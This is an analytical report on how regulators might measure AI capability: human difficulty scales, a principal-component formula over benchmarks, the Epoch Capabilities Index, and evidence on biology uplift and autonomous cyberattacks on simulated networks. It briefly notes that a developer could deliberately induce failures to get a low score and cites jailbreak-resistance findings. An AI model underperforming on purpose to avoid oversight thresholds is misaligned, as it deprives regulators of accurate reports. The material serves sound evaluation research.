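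The human scale that Burden and colleagues propose would help compare domains, because it rates a question by the share of people who can answer it, such as one in 10,000. Without one, separate pass marks for each domain are safer than an average, though someone would still have to justify each mark.

The scale is very hard to build at the levels that matter. At level 5, only one person in 100,000 would answer a question correctly. If evaluators tested 100,000 randomly chosen people on such a question, they would have a 37% chance of getting no correct answers. They would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and about 30,000 at level 4, where the proposed line falls.

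Burden and colleagues recognise that testing people on this scale is infeasible. They suggest measuring how people's success rate falls as difficulty increases among easier questions and extending the trend, using language models to find the hardest questions, and recruiting experts to answer those. Each helps a little, but the trend may not continue for harder questions, and an expert's success shows that somebody can answer a question without showing how rare such people are.

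*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries another approach. The researchers use language models to adjust results for the demographics of the people tested, and so estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. They then set a question's level with the formula

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the estimated share of people who would succeed and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2. This is much cheaper than testing a representative sample of the world, but the result depends on how well a language model can guess the performance of people whom nobody tested.

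A problem's level also depends on the population chosen. If one adult in 100 can solve a physics problem but one physics graduate in 10 can, the problem is at level 2 for adults and level 1 for graduates. Burden and colleagues think the right group may differ between domains, with educated participants for scientific reasoning and a broader sample for language. That makes sense for each test separately, but it undoes much of the benefit of a common scale, since "one person in 10,000" would no longer refer to the same population across domains.

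### Using a model as the judge

GPT-4o produced the ratings, so Zhou and colleagues checked them by having five people rate a sample of the questions. The five people's agreement with each other averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement. They then discussed their ratings and reached a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. On this sample, the model seems to have applied the rubrics about as reliably as a person would.

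GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested, and it may misjudge questions it cannot answer. This objection is not decisive, because a judge can often recognise that a problem is hard without being able to solve it. But if GPT-4o misses a difficult step, it may rate the question too low, and models that fail the question will look weaker than they are.

Replacing the judge may cause a regulator more trouble than keeping it. A newer model might rate the same questions half a level higher, which would move some models over the threshold although they had not changed. The regulator would then have to keep the old ratings or recalculate every model's scores. Rating errors can also affect other tests. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses GPT-4o's ratings on ADeLe scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so a mistaken rating could affect which questions are used to test a model.

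### Models beyond the top of the scale

The rubrics stop at "5 and above", but the fitted curve continues past that level, which is how OpenAI's o1 averages 5.33. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few good questions at the top level, so scores there are partly extrapolation. The *Nature* version appeared in April 2026, but its strongest model is still o1, from 2024. The ADeLe Team says much more powerful models and agents have come out since it developed the first version, and has asked other researchers to help build the next.

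How much this matters depends on the definition. A definition with a fixed threshold of 3.5 or 4.0 needs accurate scores only near that threshold, so it doesn't matter whether a strong model is at 6 or 9. A definition that compares each model with the best of its time needs accurate scores at the top, where ADeLe has the fewest questions. That definition would require much harder questions on the scales, and a regulator would have to keep adding them as models improved.

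## Measuring breadth with one score from many benchmarks

A regulator who wants to compare each model with the best of its time needs a ranking more than a profile, and the simplest way to rank models is to combine several benchmarks into a single score. The EU AI Act calls for such a comparison because its duties for models with systemic risk cover those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how to find these models with a handful of existing tests and one formula. The paper belongs to the same Joint Research Centre series as Burden and colleagues' framework and does not represent the Commission's position.

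### Why one number might be enough

The formula comes from principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising a large table in a few numbers. Suppose a table lists each model's scores on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in coding. On a graph of these scores, each model is a point. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding, the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs through the cloud in its longest direction. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component, which roughly measures how good it is overall. Its distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other, is its score on the second component. In this example, the second score shows whether the model is better at mathematics or at coding than you would expect from its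 overall level.

The same calculation works for any number of benchmarks. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation, r, the first component accounts for this share of the variance (a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread):

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With four unrelated benchmarks, the share is 25%, so the first component summarises the table no better than any single benchmark would. With a correlation of 0.8, the share is 85%. A large share means the benchmarks mostly rank the models in the same order. One explanation is a general factor, an underlying ability that helps with every test, like the general intelligence psychologists infer from people's test results. But scores might also rise together because a developer that spends more on training improves many separate skills at once.

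*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this method to study how models improve with scale. Researchers normally find scaling laws by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected benchmark scores for models that others had already trained. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in these scores. Within each family of models, the component scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute raised them by about the same amount.

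They then used weaker models' component scores to predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the original benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they studied 77 models and that these predictions were more accurate than ones from compute or parameter count. This is a good reason to prefer benchmark scores to compute as a measure of ability. As Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, better training data can make a model more capable without increasing the compute count.

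### The basket and the formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.
- SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents. A regulator would choose 50 of its 500 problems to save money.
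- MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, in its smaller "lite" version.

They also propose criteria for choosing replacements. A benchmark should be widely accepted and publicly available, and it should measure general abilities or add a skill that the others miss. Running it should take no more than about $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time. It should also not be saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum.

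Their worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models. They adjust each benchmark for its average and spread, find the first principal component and turn it into a formula that a developer can apply to a new model:

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The constant at the end gives a model with average results a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' results on it are the least spread out. After the adjustment for spread, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a plain average of the four results as a simpler version, which they think would lose very little accuracy.

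To decide which models count as the most advanced, the regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high is covered. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. With its four results written as fractions, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98

The published score is 0.993, because the weights in the formula are rounded.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Published score |
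|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

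Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, does not. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only as an illustration and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If o1-preview were the reference model, only two of the 33 would qualify. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the details of the formula, and it cannot be settled by statistics. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave it to the regulator, who would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations.

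### Screening and updates

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the proposal has three steps. The first excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second tests the rest on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. The third runs the remaining benchmarks only on models that meet both cut-offs, and gives each a total score. The percentages are illustrative.

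On the published results, the MMLU-Pro cut-off removes 19 of the 33 models. If failing either of the other two cut-offs is enough to exclude a model, they remove three more. The remaining models are all nine that reach GPT-4o's total, plus Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. The screening works well on this table, but GPT-4o, the reference model, clears the MATH-level-5 cut-off by less than three points, so a slightly weaker result there would have excluded it.

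Every six months, the regulator would review the benchmarks, the thresholds and the instructions for running the tests. It would replace saturated benchmarks and move the line so that it still separates the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the others.

The updates also make scores harder to compare, because a score of 0.99 is meaningful only for these four benchmarks and these 33 models. If the regulator replaces HumanEval with a harder coding test, it has to run the new test on the reference model and on every other model in the table that lacks a result. Even with the same benchmarks, adding stronger models to the table raises the averages and so lowers the other models' scores.

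### Four questions from the line

Mistral Large scores 0.051 below GPT-4o. Two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would add 2 × 0.0327, or about 0.065, and put it above GPT-4o. GPQA-diamond has about 200 questions, so two points is about four more correct answers.

Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. If a model can answer 42% of questions of this kind, its result on a random set of 200 has a standard error of

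√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. In other words, a different but equally hard set of questions could easily have put Mistral Large above the line. The comparison with GPT-4o is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both models answered the same questions and some of the luck cancels out. The proposal also averages three runs of GPQA-diamond, which reduces the variation from one run to the next but does nothing about the choice of questions.

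Hobbhahn and colleagues ran several robustness tests and used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points on every result | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
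| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Ten models removed (average) | 0.99 |
| Thirty models removed (average) | 0.81 |

They conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". That is too strong if one of the purposes is a legal threshold, because models near the threshold must stay on the same side of it. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.80 means that 53 pairs changed order. Many of the other pairs compare a reasoning model such as o3-mini with a model like Llama 2, and almost any sensible test would rank those correctly.

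The order of the two closest models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, depends on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond or HumanEval, with the other weights unchanged, puts Mistral Large ahead. GPT-4o stays ahead only when MATH-level-5 is the one left out. Recalculating the weights might reverse some of these narrow results, but that would hardly be reassuring. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their noise tests as large disturbances, but the smallest, 2.5 points, is less than the standard error of GPQA-diamond. Noise of that size in all four results would lift Mistral Large above a fixed threshold about a third of the time.

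The formula seems good enough to sort models into those clearly above the line, those clearly below it and those too close to call. A regulator could openly acknowledge the third group and look more closely at any model within, say, 0.2 of the line. On the published table, that would mean a closer look at three models besides GPT-4o.

### A strong model near the bottom

DeepSeek-R1 has the third-lowest score of all 33 models, although DeepSeek built it from V3, which passes comfortably. R1 scored poorly because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in these tests it repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting anything. Under the three-step procedure, a regulator would have dismissed R1 after MMLU-Pro without considering it further.

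R1 is probably not the only case. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. The table also gives the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a score of 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly higher than o1-preview's. That score is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results from the rest of the table. They warn that the example has many known failures and that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

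These mistakes matter more for the models concerned than for the formula's weights, which hardly change when a few models are removed. The difficulty is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Under the proposal, developers are to let the model reason step by step, give it no worked examples and use a fixed setting for randomness. The proposal doesn't specify how many tokens the model may use, the setting that ruined R1's result. R1's failure was an accident, but a developer that wanted a low score could cause the same failure on purpose.

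### How many abilities there are

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, the first three components account for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. The ADeLe Team lists earlier studies that found one general factor (Ilić), two factors (Burnham at Epoch AI) or three (Burnell and colleagues, who identified reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

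The ADeLe Team thinks these methods cannot settle the question for AI. They work for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse range of tests. But AI models change every few months, and the sets of benchmarks are small and lopsided. Burnham's benchmarks, for instance, mostly tested reasoning and mathematics.

A more basic problem is that principal component analysis only detects differences between models. If every model in the table translates well, translation will not show up as a component, and neither will an ability that none of the models has. An ability can therefore appear in the results for one generation of models and vanish from the results for a later one, even though the newer models are better at it.

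The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities while acknowledging that their performance is very uneven. This objection goes a little too far, because a first component with 69% of the variance leaves nearly a third for strengths and weaknesses that the total does not reflect. A strong general factor and uneven models can therefore exist together. By a common rule of thumb, a component is worth keeping if it accounts for more than an average benchmark's share of the variance, which is 25% here, and only the first component does. But four benchmarks cannot produce more than four components, so the example could not have revealed the 18 abilities in the ADeLe profile even if all of them vary independently.

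Some evidence suggests that the unevenness is more than noise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Anthropic's models with others of the same overall level. Across most generations, the Claude models did better in software engineering and worse in mathematics than expected from their overall level, a consistent pattern that random error would not produce. The gap in mathematics has narrowed in recent versions.

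One component is probably enough to decide which models are the most advanced overall. The case for a profile is much stronger when a regulator wants to know what a particular model can and cannot do.

### Whether a high total shows breadth

Suppose a model scores 98% on both MATH-level-5 and HumanEval but only 50% on MMLU-Pro and 40% on GPQA-diamond. Its total is 1.55, well above GPT-4o's, although it is far weaker than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and slightly weaker on GPQA-diamond. Under the formula, excellent results in one area can make up for poor ones in another, so a fairly narrow model can get a high total.

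The three-step screening would exclude this model, because 50% on MMLU-Pro is below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues introduced the cut-offs to save money, but they are also the only part of the procedure that requires a model to do reasonably well on several tests at once. A regulator that cared about breadth should keep such cut-offs even if testing were free.

The set of benchmarks is also narrow, covering academic questions, mathematics, programming and machine-learning engineering. A model could reach the threshold while writing dull prose, translating badly and understanding no images. Most models so far that score well in these subjects have also been good at others, because abilities tend to rise together. The total is therefore a proxy for breadth, as compute is, and it fails for a model trained specifically for mathematics and code.

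The method ignores whatever all the models have in common, so it is also badly suited to identifying general-purpose models. Chatbots are general because they can follow instructions in ordinary language across many subjects, and the chatbots in a table of scores barely differ in this ability. The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because it compares only models that have already qualified as general-purpose, and a single total is a reasonable way to make that comparison.

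### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that remains comparable when the benchmarks change. The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and helped to write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

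The idea resembles chess ratings. A player who solves a hard puzzle gains more than one who solves an easy puzzle, and puzzles that defeat strong players must be hard. Similarly, the ECI estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the result that a model should get on a benchmark:

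expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The method doesn't need results for every model on every benchmark, as long as enough models have results on several benchmarks to link them together.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope using two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to scores near the current highest.

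| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but a gain from 166 to 174 changes the expected result by only about one point, compared with seven points on WeirdML.

The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so Epoch AI fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026)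 in *The Epoch Brief*.

A definition of frontier AI could use this scale. At 14 points a year, a rule that covers models up to a year behind the leader would now set the line at about 160, and all four of these models would qualify. The uncertainty in a score is small compared with that one-year margin. For example, Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, a range equal to less than three months of progress. But GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is smaller than that range, so a rule that covered only the single best model would often depend on noise.

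Lee also shows that a single total hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics and 164 on one that uses only software engineering. Fable 5.1 has a lower total than GPT-6 Astra but scores higher in software engineering, at 167.

The ECI does not really measure breadth either. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A breadth criterion should work this way, but a model needs only four suitable benchmark results to receive a score, and the formula does not require them to come from different fields.

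The scale's dependence on other models is more awkward for a law. A model's score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models or tests, even if the model's own results stay the same. The ADeLe Team's main criticisms are this dependence and the loss of detail in a single number. A law could avoid part of the problem by using as its reference one of the two models that fix the scale, such as GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition. The scores of the models around it could still move, so a model just above the legal threshold might fall below it after an unrelated update.

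### What became of the basket

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years. Some benchmarks in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket were already close to saturation when they published it. They thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro nearly so. In their table, o3-mini scores 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. The best ECI score has risen by about 30 points since o1 came out in December 2024, but scores on those two tests could rise only three to five percentage points above o3-mini's.

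A perfect result on all four benchmarks would give a total of 4.90, about 1.8 more than o3-mini's score. About 90% of that gap is in GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro. Although the formula weights the four tests nearly equally, it now compares strong models mainly on two sets of exam questions. Once models reach the maximum score in a subject, it no longer affects their ranking, so saturation narrows what the benchmarks measure as well as making them easier.

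SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

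The proposed rule for saturation might never have detected this. If correct solutions can fail on at least 80 of the 500 problems, the best models may never come within one point of 100%, and the benchmark will still appear to have room for improvement. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator assume a lower maximum when some answers are wrong, but the regulator would first have to find the errors. That takes a detailed audit like the one OpenAI carried out about eighteen months after releasing the benchmark.

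A review every six months is frequent enough to replace most benchmarks in time, if somebody keeps producing harder ones. The ECI makes benchmarks easier to replace because old and new tests can share a scale, but it also depends on a supply of harder tests. Epoch AI gives a model a score only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10% and 90%, so a model with almost perfect results on every existing benchmark would get no score until someone wrote harder ones.

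## Whether general ability predicts dangerous ability

Ranking models by general ability helps a safety law only if the models near the top are also the dangerous ones. A regulator can then find the dangerous models with one broad test. If dangerous skills don't rise with general ability, a broad test will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones, so each harm needs its own test.

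How well general ability predicts dangerous ability depends partly on what "dangerous ability" means. A model can answer many questions about pathogens correctly and still give a beginner poor guidance in a laboratory. Researchers have tested models' knowledge, how well people do with a model's help, and what models can do by themselves. General ability looks much more strongly linked to performance in some of these tests than in others.

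### Hazardous knowledge and general scores

The best evidence for a link is a few years old. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests that researchers present as safety tests measure general ability. It used principal component analysis to give each of 26 chat models a general score based on twelve ordinary benchmarks, then compared that score with the model's results on other tests.

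Another test was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which covers knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Ren and colleagues count a low WMDP score as safe, so their published correlations are negative. The table reverses the sign, so a value of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models in the same order.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
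|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are high compared with the average of 0.68 between the ordinary benchmarks, though a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark and so tends to correlate better with anything. Training compute was as good a predictor as the general score, which somewhat weakens the case against compute thresholds. But the models date from before reasoning models became common, and the relationship with compute has probably weakened since.

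WMDP tests knowledge, as do several of the benchmarks behind the general score, including one made of medical exam questions. A model that remembers more of its training text will do better on both. The result therefore shows that generally knowledgeable models also have more hazardous knowledge, but not that they are better at using it.

The 26 models also differ enormously. They range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the best open models of early 2024, and almost any test would separate the top from the bottom. A regulator mostly has to decide about models close to a threshold, which are far more alike. For a straight-line relationship with even scatter, the correlation within such a group is

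r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the group's spread in general ability as a share of the full spread. If r is 0.86 and the group is a third as spread out, r′ is about 0.49. General ability would then still be informative, but many pairs of models would be in the wrong order.

General ability is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. Ren and colleagues tested models with three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The correlation between resistance to these jailbreaks and the general ability score ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so stronger models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

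### From knowledge to the laboratory

Models now outscore human experts on biology and chemistry questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. The experts, who have PhDs or equivalent experience, score 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. Models are also up to 90% better than experts at working out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment.

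In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether a beginner with a leading AI model could do the work of an expert. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

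Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus and together modeled how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
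|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the group with AI. The AI group did better at growing cells. They succeeded about six days sooner, a statistically significant difference, but their higher success rate was significant only among those who attended nearly every session. They also got further through the work overall. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

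The trial rules out much less than its headline result might seem to. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but very few people succeeded in either group. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's success rate.

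A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. This analysis deserves less weight because it was not part of the original plan, but it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect for beginners like these.

The models seem to have been poor at teaching beginners rather than at answering exam questions. They often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what careful laboratory work looks like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

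AISI's results are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result is compatible with the trial, since writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out. The second is harder to reconcile with the trial, and weighing it properly would require details of the tasks and the comparison group.

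The trial compared people who had leading models with people who had none. It did not compare a stronger model with a weaker one, so it cannot show whether help in the laboratory rises with general ability, and more participants would not have changed that. It does show that a high score on biology questions is not enough to establish that a model materially helps a novice. This matters as much for a severe-harm test based on such questions as for a test of general ability.

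### Models that read DNA instead of text

Some biology models are trained on DNA or protein sequences and can propose a new sequence or predict how a change to a sequence will affect an organism. They cannot answer exam questions, so general benchmarks cannot score them, however good they become at biology. If these models are dangerous, they are the clearest case of dangerous ability without general ability.

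Their training compute is also fairly low. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about one forty-fifth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. That exceeds the European Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, but the indicator also requires that a model generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA sequences.

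The 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, with about 22 times that much training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that such models need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, which would suggest a less strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The order has since been revoked, and none of the state or EU rules described so far has an equivalent threshold.

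The separate threshold was sensible but crude. A sequence model's abilities depend heavily on which organisms are in its training data. The Arc Institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants as a precaution, and a FLOP count does not reflect that choice. The word "mainly" also left a gap. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP on 60% text and 40% sequences would have exceeded the lower threshold, but that threshold would not have applied because most of the data was text, and the model would have been well below the higher one.

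The danger of these models is uncertain. The drug-discovery program that Anderljung and colleagues describe generated over 40,000 possible poisons, but someone would still have to make them, and the laboratory trial suggests that beginners struggle far more with practical work than with finding information. A sequence model therefore probably helps experts most. A severe-harm definition that covers only help for non-experts, like the first example in the 2023 order, could also miss such a model.

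General and specialised models are also starting to merge. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, which their trial did not test. It uses training on genomic data and laboratory protocols to reduce the errors in sequence analysis and experiment planning that held the trial's participants back. Such training could make a language model considerably more useful in a laboratory while barely changing its score in mathematics or law.

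### Attacking a simulated network

The link between general and dangerous ability looks strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

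Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

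The simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones because the model starts with access, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself and that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Mythos is a specialised hacking tool. AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports more cautiously that this, if true, would allow further rapid gains.

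Trends over time are consistent with this view. AISI measures the length of the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. As of February 2026, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR, a research non-profit, measures the same thing for ordinary software tasks, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

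Similar growth rates are weaker evidence than they look, because two skills can both improve quickly when companies invest in both, even if neither depends on the other. Comparing several models at a single point in time is more informative, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) allows this for a few models. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. The figures are percentages.

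| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into working attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench doesn't test hacking, but it ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench and differs from CTF-Archive only in the order of the top two. GPQA-diamond is almost useless for predicting hacking ability. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are 1.5 points apart on it, less than the margin of error, yet Mythos Preview scores more than 2.5 times as high on ExploitBench. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense, since writing an attack is a kind of programming and all four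 models score close to the maximum on GPQA-diamond's science questions.

Whether general ability predicts cyber ability depends on how general ability is measured. A version of Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula based only on exam questions would put GLM-5.2 close to Mythos Preview, while one that included difficult programming work would score them further apart.

### A jump ahead of the trend

Even a good general measure can give too little warning. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

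This comparison uses past cyber scores, not the model's general score, so it doesn't prove that cyber ability diverged from general ability. Mythos Preview's general ability may also have been ahead of its trend. But a government that planned its defences around the cyber trend would have expected this level of skill about seven months later than it arrived.

Epoch AI also distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and building an attack that uses it. Mythos Preview is far ahead of earlier models at building attacks, but its lead at finding flaws is much less certain. Companies with access to it reported a surge of newly discovered flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

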